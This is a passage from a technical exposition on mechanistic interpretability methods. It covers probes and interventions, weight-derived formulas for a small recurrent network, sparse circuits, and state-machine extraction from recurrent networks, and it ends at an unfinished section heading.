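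In the slow, noisy case, the belief was already easy to decode in the first three layers. But replacing the entire activation at the current position in those layers did not steer the prediction, probably because later layers get the information again from earlier positions, which the replacement did not touch. Copying activations in later layers did change the prediction.

The probabilities that a bigram rule would give (how often each symbol follows the current one) were easy to decode in both cases. Changing these probabilities had essentially no effect in the slow case. In the fast case, where the bigram rule is nearly optimal, changing them worked almost as well as changing the belief. The optimal belief was also easy to decode from the activations of a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, but changing it had no effect, and the model predicted the sequences poorly.

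These results show that a network may not use a variable that a probe can decode. An early step may have computed the variable even though no later step needs it, or the variable may be correlated with something the network does use. A probe's only input is the activations it is given, so it can't show which of them the next layer uses.

The algorithm that Dai and colleagues consider best supported is what they call a soft n-gram. It predicts the next symbol from a weighted sum over the last few symbols (four in the main test), and re-estimates the weights from the sequence as it goes along:

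prediction[t] = W[t] · z[t]

Here z[t] lists the last few symbols and W[t] holds the weights. W[t] depends on everything earlier in the sequence, so this isn't quite a function of a local window. The researchers conclude that language models use approximations of this kind rather than optimal belief updates.

The evidence favours the soft n-gram over the bigram rule and the spectral method. In the slow case, changing the soft n-gram's prediction inside the model had the strongest effect of the three. The model's predictions had converged to the soft n-gram's after 64 symbols, but still differed from those of the other two methods after 4,096.

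The conclusion about the optimal belief is less secure. Changing that belief also steered the output, so these interventions don't rule out that the model tracks something like it. The variable changed for the soft n-gram was its final prediction, not an intermediate step. Late-layer activations are already close to the model's output, so moving them towards that prediction could steer the output whatever algorithm the model uses. Changing the weights W[t] would be a more distinctive test. A probe could also recover these weights, most accurately from early and late layers, but that doesn't show that the model uses them.

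A smaller experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence that the network uses the decoded variable. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. A linear probe could recover the recent symbols after the attention layer. They combined this probe with the best linear rule for predicting the next symbol from the last eight, and the result almost exactly matched the network's own output weights. The match shows that, in this case, the network's last step uses the variable as the hypothesis requires.

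### A transformer that plays the Game of Life

Probes also came up in a public argument over whether a transformer had learned an algorithm. A 2025 blog post, *Transformer neural net learns to run Conway's Game of Life just from examples*, described a network that predicts the next state of grids of up to 16 × 16 cells. The network's developer defended the claim in a discussion that frontpage reproduces.

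According to the developer, each cell's attention averages the 3 × 3 block around it, and a later classifier layer determines whether the cell lives or dies. Linear probes applied after the attention layer recovered the cell's previous state and its number of living neighbours. The network also ran 100 random games for 100 steps each without a mistake.

One commenter objected that this doesn't show that the network runs the algorithm, because the attention pattern involves only some of the learned weights and nobody had examined whether all of them together compute the rule. A run of correct answers was evidence but not proof. Another commenter suggested testing every possible 3 × 3 block.

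The developer replied that it was hard to see what else the network could be computing, given its perfect accuracy on new boards, the attention pattern and the probes. He also extended the test to 10,000 grids for 100 steps each and found no errors. If the starting grids are a fair random sample, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such games contain a mistake. That is impressive, but it doesn't rule out rare errors. Jacob Springer, discussing his own Game of Life networks with The Next Web (2020), said that a network that fails even once hasn't learned the rules correctly.

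The developer conceded that testing all 512 possible 3 × 3 blocks can't confirm that the fully trained network is perfect. That test was enough when he set the attention by hand to an exact 3 × 3 average and trained the rest of the network to be perfect. In the fully trained network, the attention only approximates that average, and it can vary with the block's position and with cells elsewhere on the grid. A complete test would need all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible 16 × 16 grids.

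So the developer has good evidence that the network gives the right answer on nearly all random boards, and a plausible account of how it collects the information. The objection still holds for the classifier layer, because neither the probes nor the attention pattern reveals the steps it computes.

### Variables that follow from other variables

The probe for neighbour counts is weaker evidence for that case than it seems. A 3 × 3 average includes the cell itself, so nine times the average gives T = n + c, where n is the number of living neighbours and c is 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. If the activations contain both T and c, a linear probe can recover n as T − c, even if no part of the network uses n.

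The network also doesn't need n, because the Game of Life rule is just as simple in terms of T. A cell is alive at the next step if T = 3, or if T = 4 and the cell is already alive. A classifier layer that followed this version would give the same outputs as one that counted neighbours, and the probe's score would be the same.

If a network stores two numbers, a linear probe can recover their sum, their difference and every other weighted combination. In the arithmetic task, a network that stored 5, −3 and 2 separately after "5 − (3 − (2" would let a probe recover the running total of 4, even though the network had never added them up. The low score for the inner-brackets-first strategy in the study by Hupkes and colleagues is therefore as important as the high score for the running total. Checking whether a probe can recover the earlier numbers themselves would be better still, since a network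 that keeps only a running total does not need to store the 5 and the 3.

For the Game of Life network, the choice between n and T depends on how the classifier layer weights the cell's own state relative to the average, which someone could check by reading that layer's weights.

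## Deriving the function from the weights

If a unit's weights are simple enough, a researcher can derive a formula from them that covers every input, including those that even a large sample would leave out. The usual procedure is to rescale the units, look for a small group with few strong incoming connections, write out the group's update, and prove by induction that a formula describes the group's activations after any number of steps. Comparing the formula with recorded activations then shows how much the approximations in the derivation matter.

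The 432-weight AlgZoo network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, which ARC published in January 2026, is a good example because parts of it are simple and the rest is not. Its 16 units start at 0 and follow the same update as the other recurrent AlgZoo networks:

h[t+1] = ReLU(W h[t] + V x[t])

where x[t] is the next number, V holds 16 weights and W holds 256. After the tenth number, another 160 weights turn the units' final activations into ten scores, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

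### Rescaling the units

For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). We can therefore divide all of a unit's incoming weights by 4 and multiply all its outgoing weights by 4 without changing the network's output. For example, an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 become 1 and 2. Training leaves each unit with an arbitrary scale, which can hide a simple pattern in the weights.

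After rescaling, five of the units have approximately these incoming weights (ARC numbers the units from 0 to 15):

| Unit | From the input | From unit 2 | From unit 4 | From unit 6 | From unit 7 | From the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

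Each of the five units has one free scale, so rescaling can set the size of only five weights and can't change any signs. The table has 15 weights of size 1, so the other ten reflect something the network learned.

### Two units that hold the running maximum

Units 2 and 4 are the place to start because they depend only on each other, themselves and the input. Their updates are

h2[t+1] = ReLU(h2[t] + h4[t])

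h4[t+1] = ReLU(x[t] − h2[t] − h4[t])

Both contain the sum h2 + h4, which is the largest number so far. Let M[t] be the largest of the first t inputs, or 0 if they are all negative. The proof also requires the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, which holds because both sides equal a − b if a is larger and 0 otherwise.

Before the first input, both units are 0 and so is M[0], so the sum is correct. Now suppose that h2[t] + h4[t] = M[t] after some number of inputs. After the next one,

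h2[t+1] = ReLU(M[t]) = M[t]

h4[t+1] = ReLU(x[t] − M[t]) = M[t+1] − M[t]

These add up to M[t+1], so the sum is correct at the next step too, and therefore at every step. Unit 2 holds the maximum of all the inputs except the latest, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised the maximum. Here is what happens with the inputs 0.5, −0.2, 1.3 and 0.8.

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
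|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 |

Unit 2 computes a running maximum, so a short window of inputs is not enough to determine its value. At the end of a ten-number sequence, it holds the largest of the first nine numbers, which is among the last three inputs only two times in nine. The unit can still be described very briefly as a recursive function of all past inputs.

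### Maxima that leave out one input

The other three units depend on this pair. Unit 7 subtracts the latest input from the sum of units 2 and 4:

h7[t+1] = ReLU(M[t] − x[t]) = M[t+1] − x[t]

So this unit holds the largest input so far minus the latest one. Unit 6 computes the same kind of difference using only unit 2. Unit 2 does not yet include the next-to-last input, so unit 6 holds the maximum of all the inputs except the next-to-last, minus the latest.

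Unit 1 takes a little more algebra. Its total is h2 + h4 + h6 − h7 − x[t]. The first two terms add up to M[t], and unit 7 is M[t] − x[t−1], so M[t] cancels and leaves x[t−1] + h6[t] − x[t]. Unit 6 is itself a maximum minus x[t−1], so x[t−1] cancels as well. What remains is the maximum of the earlier inputs without x[t−2], minus x[t]. Applying the identity once more shows that unit 1 holds the maximum of all the inputs except the third from last, minus the latest. (All these maxima are floored at 0.)

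In the four-number example, unit 7 ends at 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. Unit 6 leaves out the 1.3, so it ends at 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Unit 1 leaves out the −0.2 and ends at 0.5.

Leaving out an input changes the maximum only if that input is the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. Leaving out each of the four inputs in turn gives maxima of 1.3, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.3. Only the third result is lower, so the third input is the largest and the second-largest is 0.8. Units 6 and 7 are enough to identify the second-largest input in one case. If unit 7 is above 0, the latest input is not the largest. If unit 6 is 0, only the next-to-last input can be larger than the latest. When both are true, the latest input must be the second-largest.

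The floor at 0 can hide the second-largest number only if fewer than two inputs are positive. ARC draws the inputs from a standard normal distribution, so this happens in 11 of 1,024 sequences on average, or about 1.1%.

These derivations explain what five units hold, but they don't show whether the 160 output weights combine units 6 and 7 as just described.

### What "approximately" can hide

The induction is exact only for weights of exactly 1, −1 and 0. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a small difference can grow. Suppose that unit 2's weight from itself were 1.02 and every other weight were exact. A value stored in unit 2 would grow by 2% per step, and after ten steps it would be 22% too large, since 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22. A stored 1.3 would have become 1.58, and the pair would then ignore a new input of 1.5. With a weight of 0.98, the stored 1.3 would have shrunk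 to 1.06, and the pair would treat a new input of 1.1 as the largest so far. (In a sequence of ten numbers, a value passes through this weight at most eight times, so the growth would be 17%.)

The weights near 0 matter too, because there are many of them. If each of the 14 other units had an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.03 into unit 2, they would add 0.42 to its total at every step. If the signs of those weights were random, the units would typically add or subtract about 0.11.

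Unit 1 is more exposed to approximation error than unit 2 because it inherits any errors in units 2, 4, 6 and 7, and its formula relies on large terms cancelling. If unit 7 had an activation of 3 and its weight into unit 1 were −0.95 instead of −1, unit 1's total would be 0.15 too high. ARC says the approximation error becomes more significant for more complex units, and that its analysis doesn't deal with this error.

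A derived formula is worth checking against recorded activations. A researcher would run the original network on many sequences, apply the same rescaling to the recorded activations, and measure how much of each unit's variance the formula explains at each step. An error that grows with the number of steps suggests that a stored value is drifting, while one that rises and falls with another unit suggests that the derivation left out an important connection.

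### Counting with a weight that is almost 1

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, studied a network with a single recurrent ReLU unit. The unit is meant to count the opening brackets that haven't yet been closed. At each step it multiplies its previous activation by a weight *U*, then adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. They proved, partly by induction, that the unit counts correctly on strings of every length only if *a* is positive, *b* = −*a* and *U* = 1.

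With a = 1 and b = −1, their formula for the activation after n opening brackets followed by n closing ones becomes

(U^n − 1)(1 + U + ... + U^(n−1))

for any U of at least 1. It should be 0. If U is 1.0005, it is about 0.3 after 25 brackets of each kind, which the output step could easily treat as 0. After 500 of each kind it is about 161.

None of the networks that El-Naggar and colleagues trained met the conditions exactly. The training strings had at most 50 brackets. In one set-up, 12 of 35 networks with random starting weights converged, and these processed an average of 92% of the training strings without a mistake. On strings of 1,000 brackets, the average was 0.4%. Networks did much better on long strings where the count stayed low, because the errors then multiply a smaller number.

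Networks that started with the correct weights moved away from them during training, and the correct weights did not give the lowest loss. So a trained weight of 1.02 would not necessarily have reached 1 with more training.

### Errors that are small in practice but hard to bound

A proof of a network's accuracy must allow for the worst way the approximation errors could combine. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write such proofs for 151 small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The weights showed a simple method, in which attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 and the network copies whatever it attends to.

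They used this description to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy, which was 99.92% on average. A proof that used part of the description guaranteed 95.3% with about four million times less computation. Shorter proofs that relied on more of it guaranteed about 70% at best.

The matrix that determines attention is the product of several others, and a very simple approximation to the product has a small error. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues instead approximated each of the smaller matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee on accuracy worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If that's right, the formulas for the AlgZoo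 units might be very accurate even if no one can prove it without a lot of computation.

### Building the network by hand

ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that extends the pattern in units 2, 6 and 1 to all ten of the maxima that leave out one input. It is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

This is a useful check on the reasoning because it shows that a ReLU network of this design can compute all ten maxima, and that they are enough to do the task well. It isn't evidence that the trained network does the task this way, just as Gray's hand-built transformer for three-cell rules isn't evidence of how the transformers he trained work.

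The two networks also may not match. The trained network has only 16 units, so it can't contain a unit-for-unit copy of the other. By the end of the sequence, units 2, 6 and 1 hold the maximum of all inputs except the last, the next-to-last and the third-from-last, respectively. Nobody has established which units, if any, hold the other seven maxima. Most of the remaining 11 units have many strong incoming connections, so it is unclear where to start applying the method that worked for the first five. These units might hold the missing maxima in some mixed form, or the network might find early positions in a different way.

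Another test would be to run both networks on the same sequences and compare their mistakes. If the trained network's extra mistakes were mostly on sequences where the largest number came early, for example, that would suggest it lacks the missing maxima.

### Training networks to have readable weights

The derivations depended on finding units with few strong connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code so that every unit had few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

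They then took 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (units, or single channels through which parts of the network read and write) and 9 connections. In the first layer of units, one unit is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines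 the prediction.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake from the circuit's use of an average, which is a poor way to count.

Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment made the model treat a flat list as nested. Successful predictions about unusual inputs are good evidence for a circuit, since the researchers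 had not chosen it to fit those inputs.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable models. Even in a sparse model, reading a circuit from the weights alone can be difficult. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The bracket circuit's components have about 1,500 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

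### Pruned circuits and single weights

Removing the rest of the network can also change what the remaining parts do. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.

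Some nodes also changed their role. One was negative for female names in the pruned model and positive for male names in the original. In another circuit, the original model attended mainly to the name, while the pruned model attended equally to every word. Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. This criticism applies to the pruning, and sparse training itself may still make weights easier to read. To avoid the problem, a derivation should include all of a unit's incoming weights in the original network, even if only to show that most are close to zero. The derivation for units 2 and 4 does this.

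Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time in an otherwise intact model. They set the weight to zero, recorded the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those positions. Then they tested the program on new text. To pass, restoring the weight only where the program applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The program also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, which ruled out descriptions that were true almost everywhere.

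| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Between them, sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' predictions had a reliable description, but most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had none. The descriptions specify only when a weight matters, so they are much less informative than the formula for unit 2, which describes the unit's activation.

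## Testing whether a recurrent network implements a state machine

The pair of units that stores the running maximum can hold any positive number, but many recursive rules need only a few states. For example, a rule for telling whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of 1s only has to track whether the count so far is even or odd. This rule is a state machine with two states.

| Present state | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 | Output |
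|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

The machine starts in Even. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 the state runs Odd, Odd, Even, Odd.

The hidden state of a recurrent network with 100 units is a list of 100 numbers, which may be different after every sequence. To find machine states such as Even and Odd in the network, a researcher therefore needs a criterion for when two hidden states count as the same machine state. In automata theory, two states are equivalent if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. For example, the activations after "1" and after "1011" may be very different, but they count as the same state if every continuation produces the same outputs from both.

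### Extracting a machine

To extract a state machine, a researcher runs the network on many sequences and records the hidden state after every symbol. The researcher then groups hidden states that seem to behave alike and records, for each group, which group each input symbol leads to. A standard algorithm merges any groups that give the same results for every continuation. Finally, the researcher compares the resulting machine with the network on longer sequences not used in the extraction. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), most methods since the 1990s roughly follow this pattern.

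The comparison has to use the network's own outputs, even where they are wrong, because a faithful state machine reproduces the network's mistakes.

Suppose a network has learned parity, and we try five short sequences with continuations of at most one symbol.

| Sequence so far | Output now | Output after another 0 | Output after another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
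| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only two different rows of outputs appear, so the sequences fall into two groups. An input of 0 keeps the network in its group and an input of 1 moves it to the other, which gives the parity machine. But a network that was correct for ten symbols and then always output 0 would produce the same table.

### Grouping by grid

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) grouped hidden states by dividing each unit's range into equal intervals and treating every combination of intervals as a cell. Starting from the network's initial hidden state, they fed in each input symbol, recorded which cells the network entered, and continued from those cells until no new ones appeared. They used a single hidden state to represent each cell.

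With two intervals per unit, the grid has 256 cells for 8 units and about 10^15 for 50 units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the grid on their own networks, which had at least 50 units per layer. The grid did not produce a complete state machine within 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states, but they covered almost no sequences of length 1,000.

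When these machines gave an answer, it often matched the network's more than 99% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because with so many cells, almost every hidden state might have its own cell, and the machine would then do little more than record what the network did.

A clustering algorithm such as k-means avoids the explosion by sorting the hidden states into a chosen number of groups. If the number is too small, different states end up in one group. The result can also depend on where the algorithm starts, so *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) reports 130 extractions for each combination of network and language, using 3 to 15 clusters.

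### Learning from queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues don't have to choose the groups in advance. They use L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a state machine from two kinds of query. To answer a membership query, they run the network on a particular sequence and check whether it accepts. To answer an equivalence query, they must determine whether a proposed machine always agrees with the network and, if it doesn't, provide a sequence on which the two differ.

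No one knows a practical way to answer the second kind of query exactly, so the researchers approximate it. They begin with all hidden states in one region and explore this rough division alongside the proposed machine. When the two conflict, the researchers run the network on the sequences involved. Either the machine is wrong, and they have found a counterexample, or the division is too coarse, and they split a region in two. The machine and the network actually differ on every counterexample, so each state in the final machine reflects a difference in behaviour on some actual input.

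The method found the right machine for each of seven small, common benchmark languages in under two seconds per language. In 54 further experiments on networks that had learned randomly generated machines, it extracted the exact machine used in training 36 times.

The method is also good at finding a network's mistakes. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. The extraction soon showed that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds.

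Weiss and colleagues could not extract a useful machine from the email network. After about three minutes, the proposed machine had 134 states, and its agreement with the network on the training examples was close to chance. They suspect that no small machine describes what this network learned. The search can also stop too early, so reaching agreement does not prove that the machine and the network are equivalent. For one network, the search stopped at a two-state machine that fitted poorly.

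Some tasks require more memory than any finite state machine has. To check whether brackets balance, a machine must remember how many are open, and that number has no limit. Weiss and colleagues extracted a series of machines from a network trained on balanced brackets. Each machine was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. They reached a depth of 8, then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted despite its perfect score on more than 44,000 training examples.

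### One-step accuracy and long runs

A machine that predicts 99% of a network's individual transitions may still be almost useless for predicting its state after a long sequence. The same is true of a network that gets 99% of the transitions of the intended machine right. Suppose that each step of a parity computation has an independent probability p of flipping the state wrongly. Two wrong flips cancel out, so the state is right after n steps if the number of wrong flips is even. The probability of this is

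(1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

| Steps | State correct if p = 1% | State correct if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 90.9% |

With a 1% error rate per step, the state after 100 steps is right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To be right 99% of the time after 100 steps, the error rate has to be about 1 in 10,000. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 steps without a mistake.

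Parity is an especially hard case because an error in the state never corrects itself. A machine that detects "New York" stores only whether the previous token was "New", so a wrong state lasts for one step. The length of the test should depend on how long the machine must retain information.

A trained network's errors are also not independent. In the bracket-counting networks that El-Naggar and colleagues trained, for example, small errors built up over long strings, and the formula above would have been far too optimistic. So the network and the machine should run side by side on sequences much longer than those in training and be compared after every symbol. For parity, it makes sense to include long stretches of 0s, where the network has to hold its state without help from the input.

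### How a parity machine forms during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extracted machines repeatedly while a network was learning parity. The network had one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units, and the training data contained every bit sequence up to length 10. They treated two hidden states as the same state if the distance between them was below a small threshold.

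At first the machine had few states and random outputs, because the network started with small weights. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each of the 2,047 training sequences (including the empty one), which meant the network had memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state. The error then fell on sequences of all lengths at once, and the network worked for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on.

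The final machine still had far more than two states, but merging the equivalent ones left exactly the parity machine. This check matters because a finite machine can fit all the training data and still be wrong. For example, a transition out of a ten-symbol sequence might lead to a state with the wrong parity, and the mistake would only appear at the eleventh symbol.

Training merges states even though nothing rewards the network for being correct on longer sequences. Van Rossem and Saxe propose an explanation based on continuity. Suppose two hidden states are close together and should lead to the same outputs from then on. If one of them already does, moving the other towards it will usually reduce the training error. All 103,460 pairs that merged in their experiment required the same future outputs.

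Their theory also predicts that merging needs enough training data and small enough starting weights. When they varied both, they found a sharp boundary between networks that kept their tree, whose accuracy on sequences of length 100 was at chance, and networks that reached 100%. The theory considers only pairs of nearby states and ignores everything else in training. They got similar results with other randomly generated machines, but not with a transformer trained on modular subtraction, whose hidden states showed no clear pattern of merging.

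### Turning the machine into a program

A table of transitions can be correct and still too long for anyone to understand. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a system that looks for a short program instead. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that can do a task perfectly, simplifies the weights, groups the hidden states, and then tries to find formulas for the transitions.

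One of the tasks is adding two binary numbers, a pair of digits at a time. The network's hidden states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry. If the input digits are a and b and the previous carry is c, the rule for addition is

output = a XOR b XOR c

new carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

The first line is the same formula as Rule 150. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, we start from the right. The first pair gives 0 and carries 1, the second gives 0 and carries 1, and the third gives 1. The answer is 100, or 4.

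MIPS can also recognise integers. If the hidden states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can treat them as the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30 of the 62 by writing code directly. GPT-4 failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved, so together they solved 43. The result shows that programs can be extracted automatically, but the conditions were favourable. All 62 tasks were ones a recurrent network can learn, they used bits and integers, and the search was designed to choose very small networks. We expect a lower success rate on networks trained for other purposes.

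MIPS labels clusters partly for convenience. Four clusters can be labelled with two bits in 24 ways, and MIPS keeps the labelling that leads to the shortest program. All 24 describe the same transitions, so the fact that one of them reads as "output and carry" is weaker evidence about the network than the transitions themselves.

### Kolen's objection

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) argues that researchers can create the state machine they find by how they divide up the hidden states. Its example is a dot on a spinning wheel, observed at regular intervals. If we write "r" when the dot is in the right half and "l" when it is in the left half, we get runs of nearly equal length, such as rrrlllrrrllll. Across wheels of every speed, these runs form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because it would have to count the r's to compare them with the l's. Dividing the circle into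 three regions gives a language in a still more complex class. The wheel is the same in both cases, so the complexity comes from how we describe it.

Kolen's other argument is that nearby hidden states may not stay close together. For example, under a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4, a gap of 0.001 between two numbers doubles at each step and reaches about 0.5 after nine steps. A cell that contains both numbers will seem to lead to different places for the same future input, and making the cells smaller only delays this. Kolen showed the same behaviour in a network with three recurrent units. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other, and after fifty steps they had spread across the whole range of the network's activity.

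The best reply to the first argument uses Kolen's own behavioural definition of a state. The task fixes a parity network's outputs, so the researcher can't redraw them the way they could redraw the halves of the wheel. If two hidden states lead to different outputs on some continuation of the input, they are different states however the researcher divides the space.

Behavioural equivalence establishes less about the inside of the network than it might seem to, however. Imagine a recurrent network in which one unit counts the 1s, and the output step converts the count to 0 or 1. Its hidden states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the even counts behave alike and so do all the odd ones, so extraction gives the two-state parity machine. Yet nothing in the network flips between two states. (If the output step only handles counts up to 10, the network will fail at 11, and a long run would reveal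 this.)

Another check is to repeat the extraction with a finer division. This will produce more groups, but the machine should stay the same once equivalent groups are merged. If the machine keeps growing as the division gets finer, the original machine may have been an artefact of the division, or the network may have no finite description.

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested how well clusters of hidden states match the states of a known machine. They trained networks on 59 languages and studied the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. When they labelled each hidden state with the machine's true state, a linear classifier could separate the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Without labels, k-means needed many more clusters than there were states to separate them. With eight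 clusters per true state, no cluster mixed true states in 58% of networks.

Another clustering method did so in 1,331 of the 1,350, but it sometimes used up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 hidden states. With so few hidden states in each cluster, a perfect score means very little. On balance, the study supports machine extraction for networks that have learned a finite machine well, since the clusters generally became purer as a network's accuracy rose. It doesn't answer Kolen's objection for tasks where nobody knows whether a finite machine exists.

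An intervention can test the hidden states more directly. In a recurrent network, the hidden state carries all the network's information about earlier inputs. If we copy it from a run that is in Odd into a run that is in Even, every later output should flip. If we copy it between two runs that are both in Odd, the later outputs should stay the same. A small change to the hidden state should also make no difference, however long the run continues, whereas in Kolen's three-unit network the effect of such a change would keep growing.

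### Kick neurons in networks that imitate hidden Markov models

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model, whose unobserved state changes at random. The networks they analysed in detail had 150 ReLU units and received only random noise as input. They found an internal structure that would have been hard to guess from the outputs.

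When Torre and colleagues removed the noise from such a network, it always settled at the same point. With noise, its activity moved around a closed loop, slowly through regions where different outputs were likely and quickly between them. This is evidence against the natural hypothesis that the network has one stable resting point for each hidden state and that noise pushes it from one to another.

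In a network trained on a two-state model, two groups of three units started these quick movements, one group for each direction. Torre and colleagues call them kick neurons. The total input to these units was well below zero while the network stayed in a slow region, close to zero as it approached the region's edge, and positive during the transition. Two larger populations of units accumulated the noise that eventually pushed the kick neurons past the threshold.

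Setting the six kick neurons to zero trapped the network in its current region, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Changing other units left the switching intact, except in the populations that accumulate noise. This is good evidence that the kick neurons trigger the transitions, and it would have been hard to get from a transition table.

The same study also shows why a researcher shouldn't assume the number of states in advance. Some of the hidden Markov models had up to five states in a chain, with output probabilities that changed gradually along it. The networks reproduced the statistics without forming an extra slow region for each extra state, but a clustering algorithm set to find five groups would still have returned five.

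### Plans that spread across a board

When a recurrent network has too many states to list, a researcher can try to describe how it updates its state, as ARC did for the running maximum. Taufeeque and colleagues did this in 2025 for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The network has about 1.3 million weights and learned through trial and error. It is convolutional and recurrent, so it applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, across the board at every step.

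For each square, certain channels of the network represent the direction a box or the player will move from there. The kernels extend these plans from one square to the next. For example, if the plan is to push a box right from one square, a kernel can also activate "right" on the neighbouring square. Other kernels work backwards from a target. When two paths compete, the stronger activations tend to survive.

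This transition function is both local and recursive, because the new plan at a square depends on the previous plan around it. It resembles a cellular automaton with graded values instead of 0s and 1s. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. It explains how plans grow but doesn't provide a complete state machine for the whole network.

### Shortcuts that skip the intermediate states

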